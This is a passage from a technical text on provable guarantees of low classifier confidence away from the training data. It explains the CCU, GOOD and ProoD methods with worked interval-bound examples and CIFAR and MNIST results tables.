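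For images, each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians over rescaled pixel values. Training fits both mixtures together with the network and keeps every Gaussian in the outlier mixture at least twice as wide as the widest in the familiar mixture. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so r tends to zero far from the training data. Meinke and Hein prove that confidence therefore tends to 1/K in every direction. For any chosen margin, they also give an explicit distance beyond which confidence is within that margin of 1/K. They avoided flows and autoencoders because nobody knows how to control those models' densities far from the data.

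To bound confidence over a whole ball, CCU computes the familiar density as if every familiar centre were closer by the ball's radius, and the outlier density as if every outlier centre were farther away by the same amount. For example, suppose the familiar and outlier densities are equally weighted Gaussians centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. For a ball of radius 1 around x = 5, CCU uses the familiar density at distance 4 and the outlier density at distance 6. The ratio of familiar to outlier density is then at most 0.060, which limits confidence to 0.151 with ten classes. This bound is loose because no point is at both distances. Even with a completely certain network, the highest confidence in the ball is 0.104, at x = 4.

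Meinke and Hein tested CCU around the 200 noise images from the Outlier Exposure test. Around each image, they took the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 10% of 1/K. They then searched these balls for inputs that each method would classify with high confidence, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the searches always succeeded against an ordinary network, a Mahalanobis detector and Outlier Exposure. They never succeeded against CCU, because the balls were chosen so that its confidence was guaranteed to be low. ACET has no such guarantee, but it also withstood every search on CIFAR-10 and all but 3.5% on CIFAR-100.

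The guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly. Test error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. On unaltered foreign photographs, CCU did slightly worse than Outlier Exposure, with an AUROC of 0.942 against CIFAR-100.

However, the certified regions leave out the most difficult inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CCU network on CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel value to change by 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC was 0 on every foreign collection, including noise. Searches for harmful changes cut the AUROC to 0.233 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.148 on house numbers, but could not fool the network on noise. A hundred Gaussians over pixels probably describe photographs too crudely to give a foreign photograph a low r.

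CCU's definition depends on the choice of outliers, because r compares the density of familiar inputs with the density of outliers. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density thresholds does not apply to r, because r is a ratio of densities.

### Carrying intervals through the network

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), bounds the network's confidence directly instead of adding a density model. It uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit in every layer.

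Suppose the input has two pixels, 0.5 and 0.3, and each can change by 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Take a layer with two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 0.1).

An upper limit uses the top of the input's range for each positive weight and the bottom for each negative weight. A lower limit does the reverse.

| Unit | Lower limit | Upper limit |
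|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 |
| h₂ | −0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0 | −0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1 |

Now let the logits be f₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and f₂ = h₁. Confidence depends only on their difference, h₁ + h₂, which lies between 0.4 and 1.1, so confidence is at most 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)) = 0.75 for every image in the region. Bounding the two logits separately would allow a difference of 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7 and give a weaker limit of 0.85, so GOOD bounds the differences.

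Even 0.75 is slightly too high, because the upper limit of h₁ requires x₂ = 0.2 while that of h₂ requires x₂ = 0.4, and no image has both. The true maximum difference is 1.0, which gives a confidence of 0.73. Such gaps build up from layer to layer in a deep network, which is why the guaranteed AUROC of an ordinary network is 0 even where a search finds nothing wrong.

GOOD reduces the gaps by training the network to have small bounds. For each outlier, it finds u, the largest upper limit on the difference between any two logits over the ball, and adds log(u²/2 + 1) to the loss. The logarithm keeps the penalty manageable early in training, when u can be very large. At u = 100, the penalty is 8.5, while u²/2 would be 5,000. GOOD also increases the ball's radius and the penalty's weight gradually, because training can otherwise fail.

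The outliers are 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but some of the remaining images still show CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence on every slightly altered version of a cat photograph conflicts with learning to recognise cats. They therefore apply the full penalty only to the outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds, and penalise the rest only for confidence on the unaltered image. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 networks, with CIFAR-100 as the foreign collection and each pixel value allowed to change by at most 0.01.

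| Share of outliers with the full penalty | AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

When the full penalty is applied to every outlier, the network is guaranteed to do at least slightly better than guessing under attack, but it does much worse on unaltered photographs than an ordinary network (0.843). Bitterwolf and colleagues consider applying the full penalty to 80% of outliers the best compromise, although ACET, which has no guarantee, held up better against searches for inputs that would fool it.

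The guarantees are much stronger when the familiar images look unlike the outliers. For a classifier of house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.97 on all four main foreign collections when each pixel value could change by up to 0.03. For MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.3, it was 1.00 on noise and 0.78 on clothing, but only 0.03 on handwritten letters. The MNIST network's mean confidence in unaltered letters was still only 27%, compared with 88% for Outlier Exposure, although it had never seen a letter in training.

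GOOD loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, both the ordinary network and the 80% version of GOOD reach 90.1%. An earlier network, trained with interval bounds to certify its labels against changes of up to 2/255, reached only 71.2%. GOOD needs tight bounds only around outliers, which probably leaves it freer to respond to fine detail in real photographs. However, GOOD is a plain stack of convolutional, fully connected and ReLU layers, and the ordinary ResNet-50 in RATIO's comparison reaches 96.2%. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from using a network simple enough for interval bounds.

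GOOD and CCU guarantee low confidence in different regions. A GOOD certificate covers a small ball around one image, and anyone with the network can compute it for a new image. But GOOD is a ReLU network, so by Hein and colleagues' theorem its confidence can approach 1 far outside the box of valid images. CCU rules that out but has no useful guarantee near foreign photographs.

### Certifying a separate detector

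ProoD, a later method, avoids restricting the classifier's design by applying interval bounds only to a separate detector. The detector gives a probability d(x) that the input is familiar, and a standard classifier supplies the label probabilities. The combined output has the same form as CCU's, with d in place of r/(r + 1):

p(y|x) = d(x) p(y|x, in) + [1 − d(x)]/K.

If interval bounds show that d is at most u throughout a ball, the confidence there is at most u + (1 − u)/K. With u = 0.2 and ten classes, this is 0.28, however confident the standard classifier is. The proof does not involve the classifier's weights, so the bound holds for a classifier of any size or accuracy. Mixing the classifier's output with a uniform distribution over the classes does not change its predicted labels, so it does not reduce accuracy.

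The certified region is again a ball around a given foreign input, and the usefulness of the bound depends on the detector. If the detector cannot distinguish a chimpanzee from the animals in CIFAR-10, u stays close to 1 and the classifier can be as confident as before. The detector also lowers confidence in familiar images when it gives them a d below 1. With d = 0.9, the classifier's confidence in its label for a photograph falls from 0.99 to 0.90. Like GOOD, the detector is trained on sample outliers, so foreign inputs unlike any of them may receive a high d and no useful certificate.
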